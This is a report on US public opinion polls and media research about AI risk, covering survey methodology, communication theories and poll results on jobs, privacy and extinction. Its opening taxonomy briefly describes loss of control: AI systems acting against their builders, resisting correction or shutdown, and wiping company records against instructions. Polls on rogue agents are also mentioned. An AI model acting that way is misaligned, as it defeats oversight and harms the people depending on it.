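# Public Opinion and Media Attention to AI Risk in the United States, and the Role of Science Communicators and Podcasts

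## What do polls and media studies measure, and how could coverage affect opinion?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that once required human intelligence, such as writing, programming and recognising images. AI risk is any harm it may cause. Pollsters in the United States regularly ask people how they feel about AI, and media researchers track how often journalists cover it and how they describe it. Many Americans also hear about AI from podcasters and video presenters, some of whom have no background in journalism or computing. Researchers use different methods to study how many people hear a message and whether it changes their minds.

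### The harms grouped under "AI risk"

Four kinds of harm come up most often.

- Job loss: employers replace workers with AI, or stop hiring. The software does exactly what its buyers wanted.
- Misuse: people use AI to hurt others, for instance by cloning a relative's voice for a fraud, faking a video of a candidate or breaking into computer networks.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built or run them, and those people cannot correct them or switch them off.
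- Extinction: AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans.

These categories overlap. Extinction is an outcome that could result from misuse, such as someone designing a lethal virus with AI's help, or from loss of control. Loss of control could also fall far short of extinction, as when a system wipes a company's records against instructions.

A poll result for one of these harms can't be used to estimate the result for another. Someone who thinks AI will be capable and obedient may for that reason expect mass unemployment but not fear losing control of AI. Someone else may put the chance of extinction at 1% and still worry about it more than about his job, because the loss would be so large. Broad questions add to the problem by combining different concerns. When a pollster asks "How concerned are you about AI?", one respondent may be thinking of a layoff and another of a child who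 no longer writes her own essays. If both answer "very concerned", the pollster can't tell which concern each one meant.

### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small sample, often one or two thousand people. How those people got into the sample matters at least as much as how many there are.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters now often approximate this with a standing panel. They draw home addresses at random from the Postal Service's list, which covers nearly every US residence, invite the residents by mail, and send online surveys from time to time to those who join. This only approximates a probability sample because, as Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* points out, the pollster knows the chance of picking each address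 but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. An opt-in panel involves no random draw, and its members sign up themselves, typically through advertisements or websites that offer rewards for answering surveys.

Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population. If people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but only 45% of a sample, the pollster counts each of their answers as 1.33 answers (60 divided by 45) and each graduate's as 0.73 (40 divided by 55). Weighting can only correct imbalances that the pollster knows about. If people who enjoy online surveys also like AI more than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education won't remove that difference.

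In 2021, Pew Research Center compared the accuracy of probability panels and opt-in samples. It gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources, and checked the results against 28 facts known from government data, such as how many people smoke or voted. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who answer "yes" regardless of the question: 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such answers distort estimates of rare views the most. If 3% of the public holds some opinion and 8% of a sample says "yes" to everything, the poll will report about 11%.

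Probability panels have weaknesses too. All three in the benchmark study overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, because people who join survey panels are also more interested in politics and civic life than average. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point. Nobody can run the same check on a question about AI, because no government agency counts how many Americans fear it. The study is therefore a good but indirect reason to give probability panels more credence on such questions.

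### The margin of error, worked through

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, because chance decides who is in it. The margin of error is the likely size of that miss, or what Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call "wiggle room". Pollsters normally state it at the 95% level: if they ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the formula is

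margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If half of 1,000 poll respondents say they are worried about AI, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%.

Six months later a second poll of 1,000 people finds 52% worried, up two points. Each poll has its own chance error, so the margin of error for the difference is larger than for either poll alone. It is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 4.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about six. If nobody in the country had changed their mind, two such polls would still differ by two points or more over a third of the time. To distinguish a two-point change near 50% from chance, a pollster would need about 4,800 people in each poll.

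The margin of error is smaller for small percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% between two polls of 1,000 people is larger than the margin of error for that difference, which is 1.5 points. This matters when polls ask people to name the country's most important issue, because the share who name any one issue is often in single digits.

Real polls are less precise than the formula suggests. Weighting widens the margin of error, an increase called the design effect, and small groups within a sample have much larger margins than the whole. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* gives the example of a poll of 1,067 people with a margin of 3 points. The margin for the poll's Hispanic respondents, who would number about 160, is 8 points. A small reported shift among one group of voters is therefore usually weak evidence of a real change. The guide recommends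 looking at a series of polls, since several small moves in the same direction can reveal a trend that two polls alone could not establish.

Polls can track opinion over time only if the pollster asks the same question every time. The margin of error covers only random sampling error, and a change of wording can shift answers by far more than three points. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. "How worried are you about AI?" and "Are you more excited or more worried about AI?" are also different questions, so comparing answers to one in 2024 with answers to the other in 2026 does not show a trend. Adding a middle option such as "equally excited and worried" also makes the results no longer comparable with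 earlier ones, and switching from telephone interviews to online forms can do the same.

### Opinion, salience and knowledge

Opinion is what a person thinks about an issue when somebody asks. Salience is how important the issue is to that person compared with other issues. Knowledge is what the person can correctly say about it. Pollsters need a different kind of question for each, and people often mistake opinion for salience.

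A respondent can easily say they are "very concerned" about AI, and may be very concerned about rent, crime and the price of eggs too. To measure salience, a pollster has to make respondents prioritize some issues over others. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a study of the 1968 presidential campaign, did this with an open question: "What are you most concerned about these days?" The study then asked for the two or three main things the government should act on. Respondents had no list of worries to agree with, so an issue counted only if they thought of it themselves and put it ahead of others. Many people could say they worry about AI even if almost nobody named it in answer to a question like this.

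Measuring only knowledge can also miss differences in how opinions change. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers encouraged some participants to follow left-leaning video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and others to follow creators who almost never mention politics. Among participants who could earn money in quizzes about the videos, political knowledge rose in every group. But those with left-leaning creators became more liberal, while those with non-political creators became more conservative, probably because they were spending more time on platforms where right-leaning material was then on the rise.

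Strong feelings also don't guarantee that a person is following the news. McCombs and Shaw looked at voters with a keen interest in politics. Nine of the 25 who spoke emotionally about their most important issue had read about it in a newspaper in the past day, compared with seven of the 12 who spoke about theirs more calmly. These samples are too small to prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that the people most alarmed about AI have read the most about it.

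### Four theories of media influence

Agenda-setting is the influence of media on which issues people think about. In a study published in 1972, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, and sorted their answers into the same categories as the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes. The issues that got the most coverage were the ones voters named most, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations compare totals across a handful of issues and do not link any one person's reading to that person's answers. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the theory, but interpreted them as evidence of influence because voters had almost no other way to learn what was happening in national politics. That reasoning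 applies better to some AI risks than to others. People can try a chatbot or watch a colleague lose work to one, but nobody has direct experience of extinction, so coverage should have more influence over how often people think about extinction than about jobs. If the theory applies to podcasts, a host who returns to AI week after week will make it more important to listeners without necessarily changing what they think of it. A national effect is harder to produce because podcast listeners each choose their own shows, whereas the voters of 1968 shared a few outlets that emphasized largely the same issues. Many shows would have to take up AI at about the same time.

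Later work on agenda-setting also asked which aspects of an issue the media stress. This brought it closer to the study of framing, which is how the presentation of an issue influences people's judgement of it, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observe in *Agenda-Setting Research*. Entman defined "to frame" as to select some aspects of reality and make them stand out in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do about it. (He calls this prominence "salience", which differs from an issue's importance to the public.) His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as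 one under which 400 people would die. A presenter who describes AI as a contest with China suggests a different remedy from one who describes it as an untested product, even if both use the same facts. The theory predicts that a long interview with one guest will have strong framing effects, since listeners may hear no rival account for two hours. But Entman also warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee any effect, because audiences bring settled ideas of their own.

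The two-step flow is the theory that media ideas reach many people through trusted individuals who pass them on. Researchers who expected to document the direct effects of radio and print on voters found that personal contacts swayed people more, according to AURA Lab's *two step flow*, a university reference page. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld then traced such "opinion leaders" in Decatur, Illinois, through decisions about shopping, fashion, public affairs and films. Katz's *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) reports that several further studies had "largely corroborated and considerably refined" the idea. Critics have since objected that influence rarely stops at two steps, because leaders also influence one another. A podcast host partly fits the theory because he reads research that his listeners never will and interprets it for them. But the leaders in the original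 studies were friends and neighbours whom people could argue with, whereas a host with a million listeners is himself a mass medium. On a stricter reading, the opinion leader is the listener who brings the episode up at dinner. The theory then predicts that download counts understate how far a message travels, and that a small audience can matter more than a large one if its members talk about what they hear.

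A parasocial relationship is a one-sided sense of knowing a performer personally. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in a 1956 essay, writing that radio, television and films "give the illusion of face-to-face relationships with the performer" (reprinted in ISPR's *Our fictional friends*). Researchers now distinguish the interaction a viewer feels during a programme from the relationship that lasts between programmes. Podcasts seem well suited to building the lasting relationship. *A content analysis of the characteristics of the popular mental health podcasts* lists conditions that encourage it, including hosts who talk about their own lives and address the audience directly, new episodes at regular intervals, and listening alone on a commute or before sleep. The theory predicts that listeners will accept a claim about AI from a familiar host that they would doubt from a stranger,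 whether or not the host knows anything about the subject. But there is little direct evidence on audio. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies, of which only 3% dealt with radio, music or podcasts and only about a quarter were experiments. Most samples were young and mainly female.

The creator experiment by Chmel and colleagues bears on both of the last two theories, and it is stronger evidence than most of the evidence above because it randomly assigned participants creators to follow. Creators who usually talked about food, humour or fashion made far fewer political videos than full-time political commentators but shifted opinions about as much. Participants also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. The effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their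 assigned creators, as the parasocial account would predict, though the experiment did not randomise how connected people felt. All the effects were modest, at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views differ).

If the pattern carries over to AI, a comedian who devotes one episode in fifty to the subject could persuade more listeners per episode than a specialist AI show. It may not carry over, because the videos were about subjects such as climate change and public health, and other researchers have had to test messages about AI separately. The main results also come from people whom the experimenters paid to watch attentively. Chmel and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound, since people form stronger bonds with creators they choose for themselves. But the effect could also be smaller outside the experiment, because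 people who seek out a programme about the dangers of AI may already agree with it.

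## What do Americans think AI will do to their lives and to society?

In 2026, more Americans expected harm from AI than expected good. The size of the gap varied from poll to poll, mostly because pollsters asked about different things and offered different answer choices.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults, reached by calling random telephone numbers on 19–23 March. When asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, 55% said more harm and 34% more good. A follow-up poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found almost the same result, 53% and 34%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey run with Bentley University, asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that survey,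 52% gave that answer, 39% chose more harm and 9% more good. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in subject and format. But Quinnipiac's figures are about 15 points higher than Gallup's for harm and 25 points higher for good, which suggests that many people in Gallup's middle group would lean towards "more good" if they had to choose.

Surveys about AI's longer-term impact gave similar results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, in which 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March expected a negative impact on the United States over ten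 years, while 17% expected a positive one. Both surveys used probability panels. A March poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, which used an opt-in panel, found that 47% expected the impact on society to be negative and 16% positive.

### How the balance has moved

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned has jumped only once, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of 52% since (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

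Other polls have shifted more recently. Gallup's "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac's rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. These trends don't necessarily conflict with Pew's, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and has since become much more so would still be in the same Pew category. Some evidence suggests that feelings have intensified in this way. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 30% said AI made them angry, up from 19% in late 2024.

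Americans' general outlook on AI barely changed during 2026, although Quinnipiac's September poll followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence on short-term change. Its second wave, from 16 June to 19 July, surveyed 1,320 people, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in the first. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Individuals' answers were less stable than the total, with a correlation of only 0.64 between the two waves. Opposition to new data centers nearby (the buildings full of computers that run AI) rose sharply, from 49% to 61% in four months.

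### Personal life and the wider world

Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better, a much narrower gap than for society. In a poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 37% expected a positive effect on themselves and 35% a negative one. It noted that people are also less pessimistic about themselves than about society on many other topics. People's own experience with chatbots may contribute to the difference. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults use chatbots, and that 30% of all adults say chatbots help their productivity while 5% say they hurt it.

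Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research firm CivicScience on 1–26 October. Respondents who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points, but those who disagreed that it would create more jobs outnumbered those who agreed by 30. When the Annenberg researchers asked simply about "the economy", which many respondents probably take to include jobs, 38% expected a negative impact and 19% a positive one.

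### Which harms people fear most

The Annenberg surveys asked what type of impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Seven of the questions come from the first wave and six from the second, so small differences in rank between waves mean little.

| Area | Negative | Positive | Wave in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | June–July |
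| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | June–July |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | June–July |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% | June–July |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 17% | Feb–March |
| The creative arts | 43% | 22% | Feb–March |
| US competition with China | 43% | 5% | Feb–March |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% | June–July |
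| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | Feb–March |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | Feb–March |
| Effectiveness of government services | 31% | 24% | Feb–March |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Feb–March |

Job loss ranks first when people are asked what worries them instead of what impact they expect. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov show a list of 20 possible harms to 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked the harms that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, "cognitive dependency" (becoming unable to think for oneself) 56% and misinformation 52%. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which is a low bar, and the sample, though very large, came from an opt-in panel. The rankings for worry and expected impact can both be right, because a person may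 be quite sure that AI will erode privacy and still worry more about their pay.

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that share is growing. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Pew's figure was 71% in June, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup's was 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Far fewer worry about their own jobs. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac poll, 30% were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. Annenberg's figure was 41%, but its question also covered cuts to working hours.

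In Pew's February survey, 71% of respondents thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. Some Americans have already encountered AI misinformation, with 28% telling Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it.

Power bills rank lower in the Annenberg table, but 26% of respondents weren't sure about them, and the survey predates the jump in opposition to data centers. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data center in their community. Interviewers asked those opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% said electricity costs were one, compared with 64% for water use and 41% for noise. So nearly half of all adults oppose a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs, though they may not have thought of electricity without the prompt.

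People tend to fear other people's use of AI more than AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic instead gave respondents a list of harms, and criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue". Neither result means that the public dismisses loss of control. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between two concerns, though many people have both, and 73% in the same poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Every harm on Anthropic's list worried at least a quarter of respondents.

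A list of risks can also miss what worries people. Pew Research Center asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed the results in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Among concerned respondents, the most common answer, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and social connections. One teacher wrote that children need "the struggle of what real learning is". This resembles the worry about cognitive dependency in Anthropic's survey, which seems to be about the future or about other people. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with a third of those who didn't worry.

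### Who worries more

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they felt more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51% (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). By 2026, Democrats were the more worried party on several measures. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks "very serious". The size of the gap depends on the question. In Annenberg's summer wave, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 16 points more likely to expect a negative impact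 on jobs.

The Rutgers researchers also found a partisan reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest; by the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence stayed at 46%, so the national total doesn't show the shift. The change of president in January 2025 is a plausible cause, since people tend to trust a technology more when their own side oversees it. In Pew's data, confidence in government regulation of AI also fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and stayed flat among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

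Young adults have changed more than any other age group. In 2021, 31% of Pew's respondents under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. In 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%. Most of the increase among older people came before 2024, but concern among the young has kept rising, including by eight points in the past year. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who say AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of under-30s with negative views fell from 53% to 47% between waves, but each wave included only about 215 people that age, too few to distinguish a six-point change from chance.

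Polls differ on whether young people are more optimistic about AI than older adults. YouGov's poll of late May found younger adults especially likely to have a positive outlook on AI, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, found them somewhat less likely than older adults to expect job losses. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer. Both optimistic results come from YouGov's opt-in panel, and opt-in samples were particularly inaccurate for adults under 30 in Pew's benchmark study, so probability polls such as Quinnipiac's deserve more weight here. Young people may also hold both views at once. YouGov (2026) reported in May that they were more likely than older adults to believe AI's economic gains would benefit everyone,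 and also more likely to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on.

Women worry about AI more than men do. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, while 40% of men and 31% of women were excited.

The differences by AI use are larger still. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month expected a negative impact on the country and 9% a positive one. Heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. People who dislike AI avoid it, which would produce the same pattern even if use changed nobody's mind, so these gaps don't show that using AI reduces worry. Worry has also not fallen as use has spread. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who have never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in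 a year, while expectations of harm rose by 11 points.

### What people know, and what they think they know

In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But those who said they knew a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited, at 12%.

Self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge, though. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. Guessing would earn about 50% if everyone had to choose an answer. If respondents could say they didn't know and received no credit for it, 48% reflects more knowledge than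 it seems to. The one-point advantage of daily users is more telling than the overall average, because it doesn't depend on how hard the statements were. The survey used a nonprobability sample, and its short quiz tested only what its writers thought worth knowing.

### The public and people in the field

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions (Rossi 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). According to Wiblin's interview with Yam, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, while 24% of the public expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women foresaw a positive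 future. Rossi notes that the gap between experts and the public narrows in areas tied to trust and social cohesion, where neither group is optimistic.

Wiblin asked Yam about a possible industry response, that people always distrust new technology. She recalled a 1999 Pew poll, taken when roughly 40% of Americans used the internet, in which 62% said they liked having access to so much information. She acknowledged that the question was quite different from those about AI, but the result gives little support to the idea that today's worry is just a reaction to novelty. She also pointed out that people chose to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

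More recent evidence suggests that insiders and the public disagree mainly about how much AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. The surveys ran in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups rated AI's present abilities similarly, but 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Among adults who use AI in their jobs, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff.

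In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This complicates the picture from Pew's survey, in which 25% of experts were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public. If staff at Anthropic expect AI to do far more, and draw the same connection to unemployment as the public, they should on average expect more unemployment than the public does. One company's employees are not a sample of the whole field, and Pew's comparison is two years older. Still, these results suggest that the public would worry more about jobs if it came to share the staff's view of what AI will be able to do.

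## How many Americans think AI could end humanity, and why do polls differ?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In April 2023, only 9% told Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the difference in questions explains much of the gap. YouGov also asked about concern in April 2023 and found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race.

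Other polls asked different questions. A mid-September 2026 poll by the firm Public First for *Politico* asked how large the risk is, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, reported in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, people rated how likely several statements about AI's future were. The table lists results from highest to lowest, except that the two questions asking people to choose among causes of extinction come last. In the question column, exact wording is in quotation marks and the rest is paraphrased.

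| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very) |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Level of risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher (17% "almost certain") |
| Yahoo, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
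| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Level of concern about the chance that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned (19% very) |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | The same question | 45% concerned (18% very) |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Likelihood of AI ending humanity, with no deadline | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
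| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | The same, within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three choices, from a list, of what is "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | The single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |

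YouGov's question about concern is the best guide to change over time, because its wording has stayed the same. When YouGov (2023) first asked it, shortly after an open letter calling for a pause in AI research made the news, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). By late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a drop too large to be chance. YouGov then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), from a survey that ended on 2 April, the share was 45%, about the same as three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable.

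### "Could" and "will"

Quinnipiac asked about the weakest claim, that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone can be concerned about that while believing that AI almost certainly won't end humanity, and a threat to humanity doesn't necessarily destroy it. YouGov also asked about a possibility, but a more specific one, that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

Many more people accept a "could" statement than a "will" statement. In a YouGov poll of registered voters, reported by the radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. In YouGov's poll of adult citizens that April, only 44% called it likely that AI would end humanity. The difference between registered voters and adult citizens is too small to explain a gap of 30 points.

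Polls about lesser harms are easy to mistake for polls about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That harm could range from a deleted file to a catastrophe, so the result doesn't belong in the table.

The option to answer "not sure" explains another part of the gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov. In spring 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's didn't say whether they were concerned. If YouGov's unsure respondents had divided in the same way as everyone else, its figure would have been 54% instead of 45%, which would account for about nine of the 28 points between the two polls. The other 19 presumably come from the wording, from differences in how the pollsters found respondents, and from warnings by AI company leaders in the months between the polls, but the polls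 don't show how much each contributed.

### Concern and likelihood

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people can interpret YouGov's question in several ways. "How concerned are you?" might mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels. Two people can therefore both answer "very concerned" while disagreeing about its probability.

Asking about concern instead of likelihood can't explain much of the variation between AI polls, at least in the national totals. When YouGov asked both questions in April 2023, 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were concerned about it. The answers differed much more for some other dangers. For example, 62% said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

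Telling a pollster you are concerned is also different from worrying in everyday life. Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI on themselves or society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. If both surveys are right, more Americans expressed concern about extinction when YouGov asked about it than worried day to day about any harm from AI.

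### Deadlines and answer scales

Rethink Priorities' estimate rose from 9% to 22% when the deadline changed from ten years to 50. This is unusually clear evidence that the deadline affects answers, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Similarly, in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely in the next decade, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. When a question has no deadline, someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2900 can both answer "very likely".

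The answer scale probably matters too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer and didn't count the people who chose it towards its 9% and 22%. In YouGov's poll, someone who saw a small chance might have settled for "somewhat likely", which counted towards the 44%. But even polls that report a simple "likely" differ. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in mid-2026, about half of Yahoo's figure.

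Pollsters and journalists also choose which answers to add together. *Politico*'s poll could support a headline of 17% (the risk is "almost certain"), 37% (adding those who called it "significant") or 63% (adding "moderate"). The poll didn't attach numbers to these words. Most passengers would call a 5% chance of their plane crashing more than a moderate risk, so a person can choose "significant" and still think humanity will very probably survive. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstated the result, because the poll asked how large people thought the risk was, and those who consider a risk moderate aren't necessarily terrified.

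### Do earlier questions prime fear?

Critics of YouGov's first poll suspected that the questions before the one about extinction had frightened people. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, then one about the open letter that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

Days later, YouGov ran a second poll to check the results of the first. It left out the question about intelligence and moved the one about the letter to after the extinction questions. Before mentioning AI as a cause, it asked how likely humanity was to end and how concerned people were about that. It then asked how likely each of nine possible causes, including AI, was to end humanity. The 10% who said it was "impossible" for AI to do so were not asked how concerned they were about it. The results barely changed. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned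 and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

This is good evidence that the original order did not produce the result by itself, but it was not a controlled experiment. YouGov changed several things at once, so one change could have raised concern while another lowered it, cancelling out the effect. For example, opening with questions about the end of humanity might have made people think of disaster, as the letter had.

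YouGov did test wording on another question in the same poll, about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, by randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions. Support was 57% with no context, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with both the warning and the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of more than about seven points. In the first poll, when everyone saw the version with the warning, support was 69%. The eight-point drop between polls with identical wording was larger than any difference between the versions.

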